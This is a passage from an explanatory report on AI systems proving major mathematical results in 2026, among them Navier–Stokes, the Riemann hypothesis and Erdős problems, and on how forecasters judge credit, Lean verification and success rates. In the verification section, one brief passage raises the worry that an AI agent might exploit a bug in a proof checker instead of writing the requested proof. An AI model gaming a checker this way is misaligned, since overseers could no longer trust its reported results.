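As the number of coordinates f rises, the number of points grows like a constant to the power f, and the number of pairs grows like a larger constant to the power f. The number of pairs therefore grows like the number of points raised to a fixed power greater than 1, which the conjecture ruled out. The method works only if the lattices don't become too sparse as the degree rises. To meet this condition, the model used infinite towers of number fields that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown to exist in the 1960s.

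Each of these ingredients was already in the literature. The new step was to let the degree go to infinity, because with any single field the gain is again smaller than every fixed power. The model turned to this approach when it wrote in its reasoning that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Most experts thought the conjecture was true, which may be why nobody had followed the idea through.

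The ε in the simplified proof is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an exponent that close to 1, the number of pairs doesn't reach even 2n until n is around 2 to the power 10³⁷, so the grid remains better for any set of points a person could draw. People improved the result substantially within weeks. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, noticed that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many.

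OpenAI's model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics. Alon and colleagues report that it generated the proof in one shot, after which people refined the exposition with the help of Codex. The solution was autonomous, meaning that the key ideas came from an AI system without human mathematical guidance. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Within weeks, Bloom and three other mathematicians had used related techniques to disprove the real-number case of another old Erdős conjecture, which concerns sums and products.

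### From the Jacobian conjecture to Navier–Stokes

AI next helped disprove another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in 1939. It says that if a map given by polynomials is reversible near every point, in the sense that a certain determinant is a nonzero constant, then polynomials can also reverse the whole map. On 19 July Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a disproof that he had made with Claude Fable 5 during the football World Cup final. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, and several mathematicians have since verified the result.

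The first known group that is not sofic appeared in August. A group is a system of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it as closely as desired. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for 27 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

The Navier–Stokes problem was harder and much better known. The equations are

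∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any force from outside. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate it, while νΔu is friction, which spreads motion out. The question is whether concentration can ever win so completely that the speed becomes infinite at some point after a finite time. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense but could not show that they stay smooth.

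OpenAI proved C and D, two of the four statements in the official description that would each settle the prize problem. In both, the flow breaks down, and an outside force is allowed as long as it is smooth. The other two, A and B, are versions in which the flow stays smooth.

For most of the problem's history, few specialists would have looked for a singularity, meaning a breakdown in a solution to the equations. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had one. Opinion had begun to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo presented strong evidence of a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, for a fluid inside a cylinder. Most later work followed their approach, which combines computer simulation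 with rigorous control of the errors. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, took a different approach in his 2021 dissertation. He and Córdoba layered infinitely many well-behaved flows so that their sum becomes singular. By 2023 this method had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many of these forces is rough.

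The remaining step was to arrange the cascade so that the total force was smooth. In OpenAI's solution, a fluid at rest develops a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, shrinking as it speeds up so that its energy stays finite. Several terms in the equation grow without limit, but the proof shows that they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. This was a real advance, and it completed an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story.

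OpenAI's staff directed the search, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. They started on 1 September because of a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was about Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge, who had been working on the same family of equations with models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force, which does not solve a Millennium problem. They announced it twelve hours before OpenAI's release, which set off a dispute over credit. Buckmaster says that progress had been slow for most of the past year, and that the first proof a model produced was the most horrendous he had ever read.

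On 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it gives a singularity in a viscous fluid with no external force (f = 0). Without a force, a fluid at rest stays at rest, so the singularity must develop from a smooth initial motion alone. Many mathematicians had regarded this case as the real question because the singularity cannot be attributed to an external force.

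### Two results in October

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions underlying a large part of theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method achieves a lower exponent. The other hypothesis was that no method can find the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network with an exponent below 3. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that hundreds of other problems have no faster algorithms either, and those arguments now depend on false assumptions.

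An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two authors then simplified and strengthened. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1 percent of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. As with unit distances, the result matters because it shows that a barrier thought to exist does not, but it has no immediate use.

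The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus when averaged over time. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October and formalized the proof in Lean the next day, and the company published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture implies Stein's restriction conjecture, which in turn implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle through every direction. Mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025, after decades of work, and this proof covers every dimension. A single proof of this kind can therefore resolve several open problems at once.

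### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s for which the sum does not converge. Its zeros determine the error in a well-known estimate of how many primes lie below a number x. The Riemann hypothesis is that every non-obvious zero has real part 1/2. If it is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below 10¹², and the estimate is off by 38,263, well below the square root of 10¹², which is one million.

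In August 2026, a research version of Claude made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, raising the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Someone at Anthropic had asked it to resolve the hypothesis, which it couldn't do, and Anthropic describes the partial result as an unintended by-product of that request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. That was a fair assessment, since proving that most of the zeros lie on the line doesn't show that the rest do. The full proof came about three months later and used a different approach.

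That route starts from an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians proved long ago. It concerns function fields, where polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. In the late 1960s Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of important cases. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built an auxiliary function that vanishes many times at each solution. A function of limited degree can vanish only a limited number of times in total, so there can't be many solutions. The number of times a function vanishes at a point is called its multiplicity, and mathematicians detect it by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivative in this sense, so for half a century the argument had no obvious counterpart for the primes.

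OpenAI's large release on 6 October included a result on Stepanov determinants, which Alpöge lists as the first step in his timeline. According to his account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge set out to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding situation in number theory. From there on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

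The substitute for multiplicity is a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard way to carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another, and each lift in the chain imitates one more order of vanishing. Alpöge says one of Claude's suggestions is enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Claude proposed using a chain of about √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X, so the chain gets longer as X grows. On 16 November, 41 days after the OpenAI result, they had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions related to zeta.

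It was an assisted solution, in which Alpöge supplied mathematical guidance. Quanta Magazine contrasts his repeated attempts with the October release, where almost every result came from one simple prompt. It is hard to tell from outside how much his guidance mattered. He knew which toy problem to start from and which analogy to pursue, and few people could have done that. But he also published the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, so a large part of it was beyond him.

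Alpöge posted only the Lean code, 17 million lines in 175,187 files, because Claude's attempts at a readable paper came to more than 250,000 pages. A release of this kind would hardly have been possible a year earlier. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College began a multi-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) reports that Claude completed it in September 2026.

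On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the length of the first version. Progress in understanding the proof has been slower. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen other statements, but it proves none of them in full and refers to the Lean code for the missing parts.

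Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician working without Alpöge's methods, had also written a draft proof, which ran to 940 pages. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of the announcement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

### Complexity theory and class groups

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own within hours. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1979. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant is a sum of products in which half the terms carry a minus sign, and the permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, using methods that rely on terms cancelling. The theorem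 implies that no comparably fast method exists for the permanent, at least among methods that use only additions and multiplications. On 24 November OpenAI released a paper on how fast a computer can in principle multiply two such tables, a question that *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) dates to the late 1960s.

Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which is hard to attribute to chance. Both may have heard the same rumours, as with Navier–Stokes, or each may have been holding a proof until the other announced one. Either way, their models had solved the problem at nearly the same time, so this result would have come in late 2026 even if only one of the companies had existed.

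On 2 December, a Google DeepMind team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in many larger number systems. If √−5 is included, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group occurs. The general conjecture remains open.

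### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The four-dimensional problem that OpenAI settled on 4 December, unlike Perelman's theorem about three-dimensional spaces, depends on the difference between two ways of comparing shapes. Two spaces match continuously if the first can be stretched and bent into the second without tearing. They match smoothly if this can also be done without creating corners or creases in either direction. The surface of a cube matches a sphere continuously, and rounding off its edges gives a smooth match as well. In two and three dimensions, a continuous match can always be made smooth, so the distinction doesn't matter there.

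In 1956 John Milnor discovered spaces that match the seven-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, now called exotic spheres. Topologists later worked out how many exotic spheres there are in many other dimensions, but not in dimension four. Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that every four-dimensional space with the same basic topological features as the sphere matches it continuously. The smooth Poincaré conjecture was that every such space also matches it smoothly, so that there are no exotic spheres in dimension four. The problem is 70 years old if dated from Milnor's discovery, or 44 if dated from Freedman's theorem.

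Specialists were divided on the answer. Work by Freedman and Simon Donaldson in the 1980s had shown that ordinary flat four-dimensional space has exotic versions, which happens in no other dimension, and this made exotic spheres seem plausible. There were also many candidates, but over the following decades topologists showed that many of them were just the ordinary sphere. Nobody had a way to prove that any of the others were exotic. To tell two smooth spaces apart, topologists compute a quantity that must be the same for both if the spaces are equivalent, and the quantities that had worked well on other four-dimensional spaces give no information about spheres.

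A disproof thus needed a suitable space and an argument that no smooth match with the sphere exists, and mathematicians lacked the tools for the argument. An internal OpenAI model supplied both. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers that construct exotic four-dimensional spheres, with the main result proved in Lean. How many such spheres exist is a separate question. In dimension seven, Milnor and Michel Kervaire did not find the answer, 28, until 1963.

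## When does a problem count as solved, and as solved by AI?

A problem can have more than one solution date. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. A leading journal published the proof in 2005, although the referees had given up on checking all its computer calculations, and Hales's team finished a formal proof in 2014. A forecast of 1998 would be exactly right or 16 years early, depending on which date the question specified.

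The AI results of 2026 raise the same difficulty, and forecasters also have to decide how much of the work the AI must do itself. Under generous criteria, AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem on 5 September 2026, when OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof, but under strict criteria it hasn't solved any yet.

### The Clay Institute's conditions

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a solution can win the prize only if it meets four conditions:

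- A qualifying outlet has published it, normally a refereed journal with a named editorial board.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
- It answers the questions in the problem's official description.

The institute alone decides whether a solution meets the last two conditions. To judge acceptance, it may look at the articles, conferences and awards that a solution has generated. The rules do not mention formal proofs, but a Lean check could help persuade experts that a published solution is probably correct. If experts advise the institute that it is, the institute may relax its requirements for the outlet, but not the two-year wait.

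Two years is also only the minimum wait. Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal, and the institute did not announce the prize until 2010. If a journal published OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper in early 2027, the earliest possible award would be in early 2029, and a delay like Perelman's would mean 2034. An award for the Riemann hypothesis may take longer, because there is no paper to referee. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge plans to write one once he can simplify the argument.

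In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Dan Mayland applies the two-year rule and gives only a 2 percent chance that AI will have helped solve a Millennium problem by 2027. To count by then, a solution had to be published by the end of 2025. His forecast will almost certainly score well, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

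The rules also treat disproofs unevenly. For Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, an answer in either direction can win the prize. For the others, a counterexample counts in full only if the institute thinks it effectively resolves the problem. If the conjecture survives with rewording or without a special case, the institute may pay a small prize from other funds. If an AI system disproved the Hodge conjecture as written, forecasters could therefore still disagree about whether it had solved the problem.

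### How three forecasting questions define success

The 2024 Metaculus question requires an AI system that operates independently and a proof or disproof in a peer-reviewed journal. It does not mention the Clay Institute's approval, so a journal's acceptance could be enough to resolve the question years before the institute awards a prize.

FRI asked its panel of experts and superforecasters more broadly whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. Assistance counts as substantial if five mathematicians in the field would agree that the AI's part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Mayland takes "solved" to mean that the Clay Institute has declared the problem solved. If he is right, substantial help from AI is enough for the question to resolve positively, but only once the institute has accepted the proof.

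Manifold, a website where people bet play money, has a market called *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* It requires most mathematicians to accept the solution, but it doesn't require journal publication or a waiting period. A collaboration between people and AI probably does not count unless the AI did more than 90 percent of the work. The conjectures come from a Wikipedia list as of 1 August 2025, which includes the Riemann hypothesis but not Navier–Stokes.

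| Rules | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clay Mathematics Institute | Not yet: needs journal publication, then at least two years | Not yet: needs a readable paper first |
| Metaculus | Not yet: no journal, and staff redirected the agents | Probably never for this proof: Alpöge guided the mathematics |
| FRI | AI's role probably qualifies; the Clay decision is years away | AI's role almost certainly qualifies; the Clay decision is years away |
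| Manifold | Not on the list | On the list; depends on whether Claude did more than 90 percent |

Some of these entries are debatable. Five specialists in fluid equations might doubt that the Navier–Stokes proof "could not have been produced without the AI", because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already developed most of the method. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to do it themselves. The condition has no time limit, so a specialist who thinks the pair would have succeeded by 2035 could reasonably vote no. Nobody had a comparable plan for the Riemann hypothesis.

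The 90 percent threshold is even harder to apply, because nobody has said what to measure. Claude wrote the code, so its share would be close to 100 percent if measured by volume. Alpöge's share is larger if measured by ideas, since he chose the simplified setting and the analogy that the proof started from. The market's creator added in March 2026 that a proof might count as a collaboration if it relies on human-written work less than three months old. The Riemann proof built on a result that was 41 days old, but OpenAI's models had produced that result, so the rule as worded doesn't apply.

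Traders may never need to decide how much Alpöge contributed, because the list also includes the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, a statement about reconstructing functions from their frequencies. It follows from the local smoothing conjecture, which OpenAI's models proved in October. If the models had no mathematical guidance in that proof, that result alone would be enough.

### The external force in the Navier–Stokes problem

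Even when people agree on how to test AI's role, they can still dispute which problem it solved. Fefferman's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements. In A and B, the flow always stays smooth and no outside force acts on it. In C and D, the flow can break down, and a smooth outside force may act on it if the force meets certain limits on its size.

A and C are therefore not exact opposites. It was possible that fluids always flow smoothly without an external force and that a suitable smooth force can still make a flow break down. In that case, a proof of either statement would have solved the problem as written. OpenAI proved C and D, so its solution is complete by the official description.

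Many experts had in mind a version of the problem without the force. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most of them leave it out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow breaks down. Some might therefore see the September solution as exploiting a loophole.

There is a mathematical reason for the suspicion. Any flow at all satisfies the equations if the force makes up the difference. One can choose a velocity u that becomes infinite, choose a pressure p, and define

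f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

Usually f then becomes infinite too, which means the breakdown was built into the force. The official description rules this out by requiring f to be smooth, which is why earlier results with rough forces did not win the prize. OpenAI's solution meets the requirement because the infinite terms on the right-hand side cancel. Getting them to cancel was the hard part, so "loophole" is too harsh a word. But the force is tailored to the flow, so the proof could not show what a fluid does on its own.

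Fefferman draws a similar distinction for fluids in a container. He told Quanta Magazine that a breakdown there might be due to the walls, whereas without walls "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning favours a proof without a force. He was nevertheless thrilled by the September result and regarded the problem as solved.

The method relied so heavily on a force that in September nobody knew whether it could work without one. The proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge released on 20 November used a different method. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao adds that the paper still needs work before it is a properly written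 proof.

The choice of problem thus moves the solution date by only 73 days, but it changes who solved it. Thousands of agents directed by OpenAI's staff solved the version that allows a force, while two mathematicians who used AI heavily solved the version without one. A question that requires an AI system to act independently is much more likely to resolve yes for the version with a force.

### What a Lean check leaves to people

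Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the intended statement. Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. Writing formal proofs is no longer the slow step, so more of the remaining delay comes from checking what they state.

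The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because they are the "obvious" zeros. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one.

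The statement was also in Mathlib long before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it 20 months earlier, in a project that also proved a classical theorem about primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. So nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's proof, and faulty definitions would probably have caused problems in the proof of the classical theorem.

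On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT began to test the code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports these checks:

1. All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
2. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code had not added an assumption of its own.
3. The 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte. An altered definition of the zeta function would have changed the meaning of the theorem.
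4. Independently written checkers accepted the proof after Sutherland had exported it as a data file of about 62 gigabytes. One of them needed 28 minutes and another a little over three.
5. A comparison program confirmed that the theorem was the same as the one in a separate file, which imports only Mathlib and leaves the proof blank.

The export matters because it is a data file, which cannot interfere with the computer that checks it. The Lean and Mathlib communities point out that program code from an unknown source could. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, whose employee had released the proof. This connection is not a worry because the verdict came from ordinary programs rather than from Claude, and dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same export.

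The fastest checker, con-leche, which Breitner had only just created, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Some people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner calls this concern theoretical because he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. An older version of con-leche could not check the Riemann proof because it did not support one of the constructions in it, but it had not found an error.

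Few other famous problems would be this easy to confirm. Mathlib lacks several definitions that the Hodge conjecture needs, and Xena describes a proposed formal statement that relies on more than 10,000 additional lines of code. A mistake in any of the definitions could turn the conjecture into an easier one. The startup Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem already proved on paper. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. A forecaster should therefore allow much more than a day between the release of a Lean proof of the Hodge conjecture and its confirmation.

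A paper's title can also claim more than its Lean code proves. One of OpenAI's October papers claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The full claim may well be correct, but readers have to check it by reading the proof. Such checks do find mistakes, since a sign error has already led to the retraction of three October papers that came without Lean code. Names can be ambiguous too. Alpöge's "generalised Riemann hypothesis" covers the zeta function and the family of Dirichlet L-functions, while some mathematicians use the name for a hypothesis about a much larger family.

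### Answers that were already in print

A proof can be valid, match the problem exactly and still not be new. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to search for work on Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open, and it found published solutions to ten of them. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems, which many readers took to mean ten new proofs. Weil deleted the post after Bloom called it a serious misrepresentation and explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution.

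The search was useful because some of these results were hard to find. Their authors had used different terms or had not mentioned Erdős, and a model that can recognise an old theorem in unfamiliar language saves mathematicians from proving it again. But finding an existing solution differs from solving the problem, and counting the two together distorts the statistics that forecasters rely on. Bloom's website listed roughly 700 problems as open at the time. At the historical rate of 1 percent a year, mathematicians would solve about seven in a year. One literature search removed ten, so a forecaster who counted changes of status would have recorded nearly a year and a half of progress without any new mathematics.

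A case is harder to judge when the model writes out a full proof and an old solution turns up afterwards, as happened with problem 333 that December. The model may have worked out the argument, or it may have reproduced one from its training text without citing it. Reading the proof seldom settles which happened. Manifold avoids the difficulty by excluding any problem that a person had already solved, whether or not the model drew on that solution.

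This risk is greatest for obscure questions. Thousands of people would have noticed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a solution to a minor Erdős problem can sit unread in a journal for decades. Any count of AI solutions to minor problems is therefore provisional for some time after the solutions are announced.

### Who gets the credit

Forecasts about what AI will do "independently" depend on knowing who did what, and for Navier–Stokes the accounts conflict. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Buckmaster says OpenAI then concentrated on the version with an outside force, which he and Alpöge had been pursuing but hardly anyone else was. He and Alpöge had also used OpenAI's Codex throughout their work. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and "did not get an answer" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

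OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

The mathematics offers some evidence about whether anything leaked. For the equations without viscosity, OpenAI's agents found a breakdown with no outside force, which is a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at a press briefing that the methods were also totally different. The Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But that doesn't show that anything leaked, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the basis of the method years before, and the agents could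 read a stored copy of the internet. Only OpenAI's training records, which are not public, could settle the question.

The rumour itself may have been valuable. Willison compares the case to computer security, where a report that a flaw exists can now be enough for others to find it by using AI agents. A company that believes a problem is within reach has a reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Rival groups are then likely to solve it at about the same time, and forecasters should not treat their solutions as independent evidence of how easy the problem was.

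The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI offered. The company says it proposed a simultaneous release that would recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster says he could have written the Navier–Stokes paper himself, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found the proof, but that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because he worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster refused. The paper OpenAI released names the company as its only author. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that this makes it impossible to separate the staff's contributions from those of the agents. Anyone judging whether an AI did 90 percent of the work has the same problem.

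Descriptions of the Riemann hypothesis proof vary, even though there is a named person to ask. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on his achievement without mentioning Claude, while Alpöge gives Claude most of the credit for the later steps.

The Clay Mathematics Institute will have to decide between people, since its rules provide for awards to persons. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize. The rules require the institute to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and allow it to include the people who published those insights in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could therefore receive a share for a proof they did not write. If the institute cannot decide on the attribution, it may award no prize, and a forecasting question tied to its decision could then resolve "no" on a problem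 that mathematicians agree is solved.

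## How often does AI succeed when it is set a list of open problems?

The Navier–Stokes proof and the other results described so far are successes, but a forecaster also needs to know how many attempts failed. Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems. If the model tried 20 problems, it has about an even chance of solving the next one of the same kind. If it tried 4,000, the chance is 1 in 400. Announcements can also become more frequent without the models improving, because the models attempt more problems. A model that solves 3 percent of the problems it attempts will produce three results from 100 attempts and 30 from 1,000.

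A forecaster therefore wants the success rate, the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, which companies seldom publish. When OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that there was no information on how many problems had $2,000 spent on them without being solved.

Terence Tao criticised how companies report AI results on open problems in his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary of his objections, companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. They don't publish the prompts, so nobody can tell how far a mathematician steered the search. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models are rarely tested on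 the same problems. Choosing the list of problems and the budget before the test begins deals with most of these objections, and several groups did so during 2026.

### The first sweeps through the Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., January 2026), from Google DeepMind, was one of the first studies to count failed attempts. Feng and colleagues gave about 700 problems from Thomas Bloom's website to Aletheia, an agent built on the Gemini model. An AI verifier rejected most of the answers, and mathematicians graded 200 of the rest. They found that 137 were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, usually because the website's wording allowed an easier reading. Only 13 were meaningfully correct: the four new solutions and nine forgotten ones described earlier.

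This study yields three different success rates. The 13 good answers are 6.5 percent of the answers the mathematicians graded and 1.9 percent of the problems attempted. The four new solutions are 0.6 percent of the problems attempted. Models have improved too much since then for any of these figures to be a guide to 2027, but every later study involves the same choice of denominator.

In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, avoided incorrect proofs by working in Lean. Their agent, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in a public library and settled nine, or 2.5 percent. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. Among the rest, the agent had settled a variant of one problem and two of the three parts of another.

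### Sixty-eight problems chosen for their importance

Both Google studies took whatever was on the list, including obscure questions. FrontierMath Erdős is a harder test. Bloom chose its problems from the 652 that his website still listed as open in August 2026, taking only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. He set no upper limit on difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, published the test on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

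Each model got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It worked in a sealed computing environment without internet access, with Lean, ordinary mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. A program then checked the proof in a second sealed environment.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3 percent, and the other four models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours. The problem concerns infinite networks that are close to two-colourable, meaning that after deleting a few links, one can colour the points with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two co-authors suspected that such a network could still need infinitely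 many colours, however few deletions it took. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if the network is close enough to two-colourable. It also proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours.

With two of 68 problems solved, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 0.4 to 10 percent. A score of two against zero would not normally show that one model is better than another, because a model with a true success rate of 3 percent has a 13 percent chance of solving none of the 68.

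The repeat attempts are better evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom reran Astra on most of the conjectures, with larger budgets and varied settings. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, while the other models had each failed on both.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
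| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The 63 others | Still open | None | – |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931, when he was 18. He asked how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if all the set's subsets have different sums. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has this property, and he conjectured that no set could beat it by more than a constant factor. Astra found in the original run that some sets can, at a cost of $405. The researchers had metered the model at about half its true cost because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. They later disqualified every solution that cost more than $300, including this one.

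About 14 of some 200 completed attempts succeeded, and ten of those were on two problems. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems. So the 3 percent is an average over a few problems that Astra solves nearly every time, a few that it solves sometimes, and a large majority that it hardly ever solves. The researchers completed two to five attempts on each of 56 of the open problems, 172 attempts in total, and none succeeded.

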